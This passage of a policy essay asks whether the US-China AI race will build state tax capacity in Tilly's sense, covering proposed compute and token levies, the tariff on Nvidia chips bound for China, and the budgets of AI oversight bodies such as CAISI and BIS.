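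These powers depended more on ships, trade and credit than on territory. Their main cities were large ports where merchants had money to lend, and water transport made it much cheaper to supply an army or a big city. Trade was also easier to tax than land if it passed a point that officials could control. Denmark, at the entrance to the Baltic, was extraordinarily well placed to profit from customs duties. The supply of AI chips passes through similarly narrow points, including the Taiwanese factories and ASML, the Dutch company whose machines the most advanced factories need.

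The maritime cases show that a state can collect a lot of tax while competing more for wealth and technology than for land, but they don't show that competition would have the same effect without a danger of war. Venice and Holland fought at sea, and could lose their trade routes or their independence if they were defeated. Venice eventually fell in 1797 to Napoleon's France, a land power with a mass army.

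Tilly also noted that where a state put protecting its merchants ahead of making war, as in Venice and Holland, oligarchies of those merchants tended to dominate politics afterwards. A government that treated the AI race mainly as a reason to protect a few large companies might become similarly dependent on them.

### Evidence that threats to land are different

The political scientist Douglas Gibler argues that threats to territory change a state in ways that other foreign disputes do not. In *The Territorial Peace*, he gives the example of Kashmir, which India and Pakistan have fought over repeatedly even though it offers little in resources or military advantage. He thinks people care about such land because they fear occupation and a war near their homes, and they look to their leaders for security.

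Gibler (2010) argues in *Outside-In* that when a rival threatens the homeland, the opposition has strong reasons to support the leader, even in non-democracies. The leader then uses this support to reduce the number of veto points, the institutions that can block a policy, as the House of Lords blocked Lloyd George's budget in 1909.

Gibler and Miller (2014), in *External territorial threat, state capacity, and civil war*, tested how territorial threats affected state capacity in all states from 1946 to 2007. They counted latent threats as well as open claims, so a state could count as threatened without fighting. Threatened states became better able to extract resources from their citizens and to repress dissent, and they had fewer civil wars. Gibler and Miller argue that this happens because ordinary people see a danger to their own lives and livelihoods and willingly pay for a larger army.

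This is probably the strongest evidence against treating an AI race as a substitute for war. The United States and China share no border, and neither claims the other's homeland. Gibler cites political scientist Stuart Bremer's finding that neighbouring states were 35 times more likely than others to go to war with each other between 1816 and 1965. The mechanism also works partly through recruiting soldiers, and an AI race needs far fewer soldiers than defending a land border.

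Gibler and Miller's results have limits, because states with disputed borders may differ from others in ways that are hard to account for, such as how recently they became independent. People also don't seem to need a threat to their homeland territory to accept higher taxes. In 1950 most Americans told pollsters they would pay more tax for military operations, although North Korea's army threatened no American territory. But they believed that Soviet power threatened them, which suggests that a distant rival can have some of the same effect as a territorial threat if it is frightening enough.

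A territorial threat would also have drawbacks for anyone who wants AI regulated well. Karreth, Tir and Gibler argue in *Latent territorial threat and democratic regime reversals* that such threats concentrate authority in the executive, encourage large land armies and weaken democratic institutions. A leader who faced fewer checks could find it easier both to raise taxes and to ignore a regulator.

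The AI race comes closest to Gibler's kind of threat in Taiwan. Its people face a neighbour that claims their whole country, so his theory would predict that they are more willing to pay than Americans are. Beijing also sees the dispute as territorial, because it regards the island as Chinese land. Taipei or Beijing might therefore find it easier to raise money for a conflict over Taiwan than for a competition over language models, but the cause would be an old territorial claim that the chip factories have made more important.

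AI could also let a foreign state threaten targets deep inside a country without invading it. The New Atlantis' *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* describes how, in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in cargo trucks and struck bombers as far away as Siberia, while Israel attacked Iran's air defences with drones launched from inside Iran. These attacks suggest that distance no longer protects a large country's bases and power stations.

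The essay's forecast is a thought experiment in which capable states respond by hardening their borders and registering and tracking everyone inside them. Such records would also make people easier to tax, but they would seriously harm civil liberties. Nobody has tested whether attacks of this kind make the public as willing to pay taxes as the threat of occupation does. The attacks would at least affect people's daily lives, unlike a Chinese model's lead on a benchmark.

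## Who pays for the AI race, and whether it would lead to a levy on compute

Even frightened leaders have little reason to raise taxes unless they have something to pay for, and so far companies have paid for most of the AI race. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to company forecasts added up in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier (Chang, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, 2026).

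This spending equals about 2.4 per cent of American national income. The average military build-up in Marzian and Trebesch's data, outside the world wars, cost about 1.5 per cent, and governments usually paid for part of it with taxes. So the AI race already costs as much as some past arms races that led governments to raise taxes, but shareholders and lenders are paying for it. The comparison is rough, because some of the data centres are abroad and the total includes things like warehouses. Amazon, for example, spent $79 billion in the third quarter, of which $51 billion went to its cloud-computing division.

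### How much difference a tax rise would make

The US government spends very little on AI by comparison. In July 2026 the White House promised $5 billion for AI in scientific research (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026). The money will come from the budgets of the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. The government is therefore paying for this part of the race by cutting other programmes, without raising new revenue.

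Military spending is larger. The Defense Department's budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for drones. The department also buys directly from leading AI developers, through contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Phenomenal World's *Defense Dividends* (2026). Secret programmes would add an unknown amount.

Suppose all this comes to $20 billion a year. The four companies spend that much in ten days. If Congress raised taxes to double the government's AI spending, the country's total would rise from about $750 billion to $770 billion, an increase of less than 3 per cent.

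Even a much larger tax rise would do little to improve America's position against a rival. In Gennaioli and Voth's model of war, when λ is 1, a country's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined spending. If the United States spends $750 billion and its rival spends $100 billion, the United States has an 88.2 per cent chance of winning. Spending another $100 billion a year from taxes, about 2 per cent of federal revenue, would raise that to 89.5 per cent. The gain would be smaller if the tax fell on the AI companies, because they would have less to invest.

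An AI race may not work like that contest, and a government could spend the money on things companies neglect, such as protecting hospitals from cyberattacks. Still, a president seems unlikely to ask voters for a war tax that adds so little to what companies already spend.

This could change if the companies ran short of money. Over the 12 months to September 2026, the four companies had a combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) of $62 billion, 70 per cent less than a year before. Fitzgerald nevertheless thinks their spending will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027. If investors lost patience and the government replaced a third of this year's spending, it would need about $240 billion a year, or 0.8 per cent of national income. A sum that large would make the second premise, that the threat makes the state need revenue, much more plausible for the United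 States.

### Countries where public money matters more

The same $100 billion would help the country that is behind far more. In the example above, it would double the rival's spending and raise its chance of winning from 11.8 to 21.1 per cent.

China is closer to that position. Its government does not publish a total for AI, but Bank of America estimated in 2025 that Chinese investment in AI that year would reach 600–700 billion yuan ($84–98 billion). The bank expected up to 400 billion yuan to come from government and only about $24 billion from the big internet companies, though the companies have since increased their spending. On those figures the state pays about 60 per cent, so doubling its contribution would increase total investment by about 60 per cent.

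Even so, Beijing has paid without new taxes. In 2024, for example, it set up a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan with capital from the finance ministry and state-owned banks. This is extractive capacity in Wang's broad sense, since the state directs capital that banks already hold. China therefore fits the second premise better than the United States does, but offers little support for the third, that the state meets its need by building its capacity to tax.

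Smaller countries without technology giants also depend more on public money. South Korea roughly tripled its government budget for AI in 2026, to about 10 trillion won ($7 billion), and raised its corporate tax rate by one percentage point that year. The new government raised the tax mainly to reverse its predecessor's cuts, and it also planned to borrow more, so the two increases fit Tilly's theory less well than they seem to.

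The European Union itself has committed only small sums. According to Phenomenal World, the European Defence Fund has committed €800 million to AI, digital and cyber projects, and a further €1 billion fund is meant to help defence start-ups grow. The European Commission has encouraged member states to direct at least 10 per cent of their defence spending to European AI and quantum-computing firms. By one projection, member states will spend €3.4 trillion on defence by 2035, and 10 per cent of that would be about €340 billion. Governments could take this money from defence budgets they already plan to increase. Any new taxes would then be for rearmament in general, mainly because of Russia.

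### What governments have done instead of taxing

American governments have mostly supported the race by collecting less tax. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, reports that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. That is nearly four times the $20 billion assumed above for public spending on AI, though not all of the tax breaks were for AI. According to figures Ramzanali cites, Amazon's effective federal income tax rate was 1.4 per cent and Alphabet's was 7.9 per cent, against a standard rate of 21 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit.

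One of the main tax breaks is bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the cost of equipment immediately. A company that buys $10 million of servers can take $2.1 million off its tax bill this year, instead of $420,000 a year for five years. The government eventually gets much of this back, because the company can't deduct the cost of those servers again in later years. But a company that buys more equipment each year can keep putting off the tax.

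American states give up revenue too, by exempting data centres from sales tax or reducing their property tax. A 6 per cent sales tax on $1 billion of servers would bring in $60 million. States that waive it already have the office and the legal power to collect it, but fear losing the data centre to another state. Their rivalry reduces revenue because they compete by lowering taxes, whereas Tilly's rulers competed by building armies, which they had to pay for.

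The federal government has also kept borrowing. The 2025 budget law left a $4.1 trillion fiscal hole, according to the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group. Congress passed the law while leaders of both parties were describing AI as a race with China. It had similarly cut income tax in 1981 while President Reagan was warning about Soviet weapons.

The government has also begun to take shares in companies. In August 2025 it acquired about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in return for grants it had already promised. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that President Trump said in December 2026 that he had thought about taking a stake in Nvidia. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax that would give the public half of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The plan includes dividend payments and money for housing,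 according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

Governments offer land and electricity too. The US Energy Department has picked four of its own sites for private data centres, and some Chinese provinces have cut electricity bills by as much as half for data centres that use Chinese chips.

Few of these measures make a government better at collecting tax. A government that owns shares can receive dividends without assessing anyone's income. According to Tilly, the English expected their kings to live on revenue from royal property until the sixteenth century, and a government funded by dividends from Intel and Nvidia would be in a similar position. Providing cheap land and electricity creates no tax records, and borrowing postpones the need to collect tax.

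Tax breaks may be a partial exception. To exempt servers from sales tax, a state has to define what counts as a data centre and check which purchases qualify. It then has a list of who owns the equipment, which it could use to tax the equipment later. But this gain in fiscal capacity is small compared with the revenue the state gives up.

### What a compute levy could tax

A levy could apply to chips, to the computing power companies use, or to what models produce. The last is usually called a token tax. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes.

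| Levy on | What the government would measure | Likely collector | Who would pay it first | How to avoid it by going abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Price or number of chips | Customs or the sales tax office | Importers and data centre owners | Install the chips in another country |
| Computing power used | Hours of chip time, or calculations | The tax office, from data centre records | Data centre operators | Rent data centres in another country |
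| Model output | Tokens, or the price customers pay for them | The sales tax office | AI companies | Hard if the tax depends on where the customer is |

The company that pays a levy may not be the one that bears the cost. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip tax might come largely out of its profits, because charging buyers more would mean losing some of them. With more competition among chipmakers, data centres would pay higher prices and pass them on. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that the cost would build up as products passed from one company to the next. A bank that uses AI to check loans would pay more for it and charge borrowers more. The bank's suppliers could reclaim the tax they paid on chips under a value-added tax, but not under a simple chip tax.

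Chips are the easiest to measure, because each sale has a price and an invoice. But a tax on new chips would miss the millions that companies already own, so it would favour companies that bought early.

Computing power is harder to define. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act charges for "computational processing" in units of 10 kilobytes of data, which Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, calls an odd choice. Kilobytes measure how much data goes through a computer, which is a poor guide to how much work the computer does with it. A large language model performs far more calculations than a spell-checker on the same 10-kilobyte letter.

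Taxing the electricity that data centres use would be simpler, since they already have meters. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for taxes on AI companies based partly on their energy use. A company could lower its tax bill by buying more efficient chips, which would help the power grid but would also let it do more computing for the same tax. A tax on the computing used to train models has a similar weakness. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out that the base of such a tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

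Economists disagree about whether taxing compute is a good idea. According to Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson has called it a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". Albrecht thinks it is about as bad as a tax can be by the usual standards of public finance, because it would make companies avoid a useful input. That judgement assumes the market price of computing already accounts for any harm to other people. If training a dangerous model puts the public at risk, discouraging it could do more good than harm, though a tax on all computing would discourage other uses, such as weather forecasting, just as much.

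Governments can charge token taxes where the customer lives. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge at the point of sale, so that a country without data centres could still tax the AI its people use. A developer that moved its computers from Texas to Norway would still owe tax on its American sales. But a company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines buys no tokens, so a high tax would push large customers towards open models.

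Models also divide text into tokens differently, so a fixed tax per token would fall unevenly and encourage developers to use longer tokens. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, head of the conservative policy group American Action Forum, asks how anyone would identify a single token, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

A bill by Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee avoids part of this problem by taxing value. Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that a large AI company would owe the larger of 2 per cent of the value of its tokens and 3 per cent of its revenue from AI services. The token charge would be larger only if the tokens were worth more than 1.5 times that revenue, which could happen if a company gave away much of its service. The rates would rise if unemployment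 went above 5 per cent.

### Why people want these levies

The main argument for taxing AI in the United States is about jobs and has little to do with rivalry with China. The House bill would pay for jobs in fields such as construction and child care. Kelly wants an "AI Horizon Fund" to deal with job losses, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), and Senator Ron Wyden would use part of a new excise tax to help displaced workers. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, traces the idea to Bill Gates's 2017 proposal for a tax on robots. None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026.

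Job losses from AI may create a much greater need for revenue than the race does. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to Ramzanali. If AI reduced those taxes by 10 per cent, the government would lose about $375 billion a year, nearly 20 times the $20 billion assumed for its AI spending. Taxes on higher profits would make up for some of that loss. Governments could therefore introduce new AI taxes for reasons that have little to do with Tilly's theory.

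Rivalry probably makes a compute levy less likely, because the levy would make it more expensive for the country's own companies to compete. In 1909 Lloyd George paid for battleships by taxing high incomes and land, and had no reason to tax the shipyards that built them. A government that believes in an AI race would likewise have reason to tax almost anything other than compute. According to the Tax Policy Center, an AI tax that sharply reduces the use of AI raises little money, so one that raises a lot probably does little to slow AI down. A government in a race would want, at most, a tax that raises money without slowing AI much.

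### The American charge on chips for China

The United States has one levy that came out of the rivalry, on chips bound for China. It began as an informal deal. In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a relatively weak AI chip. It later allowed such sales after Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay it 15 per cent of the revenue from them. Export Compliance Daily (2025) cites an official who said that the export licences did not mention the payment. A Wall Street research firm estimated that the deal would raise about $2 billion, according to the Tax Policy Center.

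In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received 25 per cent. Jensen Huang, the Nvidia chief executive who agreed the terms, told members of Congress a year later that the president had first asked for 50 per cent. Huang suggested 15, and accepted 25 when the president decided on it, as Cameron reports.

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees in connection with export licences, so the administration charged for these exports through an import tariff. Nvidia's supplier makes the chips in Taiwan. Under the rules of January 2026, they have to go to the United States first, where an independent laboratory checks that they are no more powerful than the rules allow. Customs charges 25 per cent of their value when they arrive, and Nvidia can then send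 them on to China.

The proclamation that created the tariff, Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses, so in effect the government is taxing its rival's compute. But the president also asked for a report on data-centre chips by July 2026 to help him decide whether to change the tariff.

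The tariff's legal basis is weak. The president imposed it under a law that allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. But the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) points out that the exemptions for domestic use suggest the tariff is really a fee for permission to export. It adds that a court could also treat the tariff as an unconstitutional export tax, since the chips might never enter the country without the testing rule. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the charge plainly illegal because only Congress can impose a new tax. Nvidia has little reason to sue, since the government could refuse the export licences if it lost.

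The government does not appear to have published what it has collected. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter ending in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A 25 per cent charge on those sales would raise $600 million, or about $2.4 billion over a full year at the same pace. That is about 0.05 per cent of federal revenue, which is more than $5 trillion a year.

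Even that may not last, because Nvidia said in November that it was no longer shipping H200 chips and had no current plans to resume, without giving a reason. The Commerce Department had by then approved the sale of nearly 580,000 of them. Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and around 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

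The chip charge at first seems to fit Tilly's point, which follows the economist Gabriel Ardant, that a state can cheaply tax trade at a few checkpoints. Britain collected much of its revenue from customs and excise, which cost considerably less to collect than land taxes, despite smuggling. The chip charge should cost even less to collect, because one company sells most of the chips and customs officers already know how to value a shipment.

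But Denmark could tax the Baltic trade because ships had to pass its coast. Chips going from Taiwan to China do not naturally pass through the United States, so the American government had to create the checkpoint by law. China could also end the revenue if it stopped buying the chips, while Baltic merchants could not easily stop trading.

The charge also gives the government a financial interest in letting its rival, China, buy the chips that the government is supposed to be withholding, because the Treasury earns more when China buys more computing power. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi objected to the 2025 deal for this reason, saying that the country shouldn't gamble with national security to raise revenue.

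The charge is weak evidence of fiscal capacity. Tilly argued that costlier activities leave more organisation behind, and this tax costs so little to collect that it should leave hardly any. States with weak tax systems have often relied on export taxes, which made up 10 to 40 per cent of tax revenue in countries such as Uganda, Haiti and Thailand in the 1960s and 1970s, according to Fortune (2025). A rate negotiated between a president and a chief executive is also closer to tribute, which Tilly placed between plunder and bureaucratic taxation, than to a regular tax. Replacing the informal share with a published tariff was a step towards regular taxation, although it relied on the existing customs service. The testing rule and the exemptions may be more useful if they lead officials to keep records of where advanced chips go.

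### What rate would raise a billion dollars

A levy on compute within the United States would have a far larger base than the chip charge. The rate it needs is

rate = revenue wanted ÷ (spending on compute × share that the levy reaches)

The four companies will spend about $730 billion in 2026, but some of this is for land and buildings. Google says about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment. If the same share applies to all four companies, they will spend about $475 billion on compute. The government would need to levy about 0.21 per cent of that spending to raise $1 billion, which would add $63 to the price of a $30,000 chip.

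Some of this equipment is in other countries, and companies would find ways to avoid part of the levy. If the levy reached only two-thirds of the spending, the rate would have to be about 0.32 per cent. A company building a $10 billion data centre would then owe about $20 million, which is unlikely to make it build abroad instead.

The other levies could raise the same amount from smaller bases. The House bill's 3 per cent levy would require $33 billion of taxable AI revenue, and the 25 per cent chip charge would require $4 billion of sales to China a year.

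To pay for an arms race with a levy on compute, the government would need to raise roughly $450 billion a year, which is what an average past build-up would cost. That would require a rate of about 95 per cent on $475 billion of compute spending, even if the levy did not reduce the number of chips companies bought.

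## Whether the money would reach AI regulators and auditors

A levy that raised $1 billion a year would bring in slightly more than the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends. An AI regulator with a $1 billion budget would cost about 0.02 per cent of federal revenue. The four big technology companies spend $1 billion on buildings and equipment in half a day. Congress could easily pay for such a regulator from existing taxes, so a lack of fiscal capacity is probably not why the United States doesn't have one.

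### What AI oversight bodies spend

Governments spend far less on checking AI than on checking aircraft, medicines or reactors. The figures below are from different years, and most are rounded.

| Body | Annual budget | Staff | Legal power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | $10 million (2026) | Money for about 20 people | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million (2026) | Over 100 technical staff (2025) | None |
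| EU AI Office | €46.5 million at its launch (2024) | About 125 (2025) | Can demand information and impose fines |
| US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls | $235 million (2026) | 585 positions (2024) | Can refuse export licences and impose fines |
| Safety office of the US Federal Aviation Administration | About $1.8 billion (2024) | About 7,500 | Can ground aircraft |
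| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | About $7 billion (2024) | About 19,000 | Can keep a drug off the market |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About $950 million (2024) | About 2,900 | Can shut down a reactor |

The estimate for CAISI is based on hiring costs at BIS. The Commerce Department asked Congress for nearly $152 million to add 313 people there, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That is about $486,000 per person, including equipment and other costs. At that rate, $10 million pays for about 20 people and $1 billion for about 2,000.

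The older regulators do much more than test products. The FDA also inspects food, so its budget is only a rough guide to what AI oversight should cost. Britain is a better comparison. CAISI's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), although the British government collects less than a third as much revenue as the US federal government. Congress gave CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million for 2024, and the budget did not grow over the next two years, even though American leaders talked a great deal about the race.

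### Pay, access and authority

Extra money would not by itself get CAISI the people it needs. Most US civil servants can't earn more than about $197,000 a year, while leading AI developers often pay experienced researchers several times that. Congress can make exceptions but tends to limit their number. A House bill of June 2026 would cap how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the cap and then withdrew the proposal, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

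Experts also need access to the models they test. CAISI and the British institute see unreleased models only because developers have agreed to share them. Both therefore have a reason to avoid embarrassing a developer, which could decline to share its next model. Neither can stop a release, however bad the test results are.

The EU AI Office has legal authority but is short of staff. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. But it has about 125 people, many of whom work on other things, such as promoting AI in industry. More money would probably help the EU AI Office most, since it already has the authority to act on what its staff find.

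CAISI has also had problems that a bigger budget would not fix. ABC News reports that CAISI hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, has been filling in. By August CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why.

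Money matters more in poorer countries. A government that collects $5 billion a year would need 1 per cent of its revenue to run a $50 million institute. The same share of American federal revenue would be more than $50 billion. Fiscal capacity therefore does limit regulation in poorer countries. But these countries are mostly not competing in the AI race, so fear of losing it is unlikely to improve their tax systems through the process Tilly described, even though their regulators would benefit most from the revenue.

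Poorer countries also have less leverage, because a developer with few customers in a country can leave. These countries can save money by relying on tests done elsewhere, as many small drug regulators do with medicines approved by American or European regulators. This works only if the richer countries publish their results, and CAISI has stopped publishing its own.

### Three ways to pay for oversight

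A legislature can fund a regulator by appropriation, which means voting it money from general taxes, usually every year. CAISI and BIS get nearly all their money this way, and it is the only one of the three methods that depends directly on fiscal capacity. It also allows whoever controls the next budget to cut the regulator's funding.

The second method is to charge fees to regulated companies. In fiscal 2025, the FDA charged about $4.3 million for a new drug application with clinical data. Fees fund a little under half of the FDA's budget and about two-thirds of its work on medicines. Owners of nuclear reactors pay the Nuclear Regulatory Commission more than $5 million a year for each reactor, and fees cover about 85 per cent of the commission's costs.

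Collecting such fees takes very little fiscal capacity. An income tax office has to find out what millions of people earn, and many of them don't want to disclose it. A nuclear regulator knows where every reactor is, and an owner that refuses to pay could lose its licence. If ten AI developers split the cost of a $1 billion regulator equally, the regulator would have to send only ten bills of $100 million each.

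However, a regulator can charge fees only if it controls something companies need. Drug companies pay because they can't sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it. CAISI has no such approval power, so a developer that didn't want to pay could skip the test. A government therefore needs legal authority before it can charge such fees, however good its tax system is. Once it has that authority, it can fund a regulator without improving its tax system.

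The EU's Digital Services Act charges very large online platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05 per cent of a company's worldwide annual net income. The European Commission had no difficulty finding the companies, but it set out its method of calculating the fees in the wrong kind of legal act. An EU court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok in 2025 for that reason, though it gave the Commission time to correct the mistake.

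Fees can also make a regulator dependent on the companies it supervises. Congress renews the FDA's drug fees every five years, after the agency negotiates with the industry over how quickly it will review applications. Faster reviews help patients when the drug is good, but the negotiations give companies influence that other groups have to work harder to get. An AI regulator that relied on fees from five or six developers would be in an even weaker position, since one developer could provide a fifth of its income.

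Governments can also require companies to buy audits from private firms, so the money never passes through the treasury. American companies listed on a stock exchange have had to pay outside auditors to check their accounts since the 1930s. Governments could similarly require AI developers to hire auditors to check their security or repeat their safety tests.

The audited company then pays its own auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. Listed companies paid most of the board's 2025 budget of about $400 million, which is 40 times what CAISI has for testing AI.

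An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid affects how honestly they report. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator, which already required factories to hire pollution auditors. For some factories, the regulator chose the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central pool and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

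Running a central pool of that kind takes a small office and a law that makes companies pay into it. Finding auditors for AI would be harder, because few people outside the developers know how to test an advanced model, and it is less clear what an AI auditor should measure than what an auditor checking chimney smoke should.

### The agency that the race has enlarged

BIS fits Tilly's argument better than any other American agency that deals with AI. It decides which advanced chips may leave the country and investigates people who smuggle them. In July 2026 its head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended its budget at a congressional hearing whose title included "the AI Arms Race". The full title of his testimony a year earlier, the Department of Commerce's *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget*, included the same phrase. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) noted that President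 Trump was asking for more money for BIS while agencies across the government faced steep cuts.

| Fiscal year | BIS budget | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About $93 million | Enacted |
| 2025 | $191 million | Enacted |
| 2026 | $303 million | White House request and House committee bill |
| 2026 | $235 million | Enacted |
| 2027 | $450 million | White House request and House committee bill |
| 2027 | $414.2 million | Senate committee draft |

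The House figures for 2026 come from Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025), and those for 2027 from House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. The Senate figure, which would increase the bureau's budget by about 76 per cent, comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), a draft dated 12 November that the committee prepared for its own use.

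None of the 2027 amounts is law. The stopgap act that now funds the government expires on 11 December. According to Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Congress will most likely pass another, which would generally keep agencies at existing funding levels. One senator on the appropriations committee expected the new act to last until February or March. Unless Congress makes an exception for BIS, the bureau would start 2027 funded at the 2026 rate.

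The bureau's growth is due only partly to the AI race, and partly to a real war, Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, shows that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, or rose by 52 per cent after inflation. About 60 per cent of the increase came in 2022 and 2023, when Congress wanted BIS to enforce sanctions on Russia and to set up an office to protect communications technology from foreign adversaries.

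The Ukraine money also produced a small ratchet effect. BIS used it to create 57 temporary positions, and GAO found that BIS later moved 56 of them into vacant permanent posts. The war therefore helped BIS fill posts that already existed and keep them filled.

Rivalry has not always protected BIS from cuts. In March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million that Congress had provided, 10.5 per cent of the bureau's budget, according to a letter of complaint from senators quoted in Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. For 2026 the president asked for an increase of $112 million, and Congress approved $44 million. American leaders described AI as a race throughout this period.

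BIS can also argue that it brings in more in fines than it costs. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, said that BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, well above its budget that year. A settlement announced since then, with the equipment maker Applied Materials, was for $252 million. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Congress that new agents would bring in far more in fines than they cost. A few large cases account for much of the total, so the income could fall sharply in a year without one. The argument still appeals to legislators who don't want to raise taxes, but CAISI can't make it because it has no power to impose fines.

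### Whether a bigger export bureau could regulate AI at home

A larger BIS would know more about AI, but mostly about where the chips go, because most of the new money would pay for investigators. Kessler asked for 370 more positions in enforcement and 38 for engineers and other technical experts who assess exports. Between 2013 and 2024, enforcement positions rose from 171 to 247, while positions in the office that reviews licences rose from 217 to 218. Tracing a server through shell companies in Southeast Asia is a valuable skill, but it would not help much in deciding whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

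The bureau's responsibilities are moving closer to the models. In November 2026 it issued a rule on AI chips that also covers some foreign data centres whose customers use computing power remotely, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). To enforce the rule, officials will have to learn who is using large amounts of compute abroad. A regulator of American developers would need similar information about data centres at home, and could copy the bureau's forms and methods if Congress gave it the authority.

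BIS already regulates one kind of product sold in the United States, connected vehicles, which communicate over the internet. Its rule bans certain Chinese and Russian software in passenger cars from the 2027 model year and certain hardware from 2030. Kessler said several carmakers had decided to remove such technology. So rivalry can produce domestic regulation that changes what companies sell. However, the rule restricts components by origin, so it allows a badly designed American one. An AI rule on the same pattern would exclude Chinese models without restricting American ones.

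The bureau also investigates whether imports threaten national security, which is the legal basis for the tariff on chips bound for China. The White House asked for an extra $20 million for this work. Here rivalry is enlarging an office that helps the government raise revenue. Customs officers still collect the money, but the bureau is probably the closest thing in the American AI race to the fiscal offices that Tilly described.

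BIS may also struggle to turn a sudden increase into lasting expertise. The White House wants it to have 1,077 positions in 2027, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*, up from 585 in 2024. About 9 per cent of those 585 were vacant, and GAO found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan. It made one in 2016, but its budget requests stopped mentioning the plan after 2017, and the staff who worked on it had left.

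### What Congress has offered CAISI

The House bill of June 2026 would establish CAISI in law, so a president could no longer abolish it by reorganising the Commerce Department. The bill would also authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice CAISI's present budget. The House science committee approved it unanimously.

An authorisation only sets an amount that the appropriations committees may later grant, reduce or ignore. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it and said it was not yet possible to know how much CAISI needed. Roll Call reports that the committee's chairman also supported an increase. Even $100 million would be less than a quarter of what the Senate draft gives BIS.

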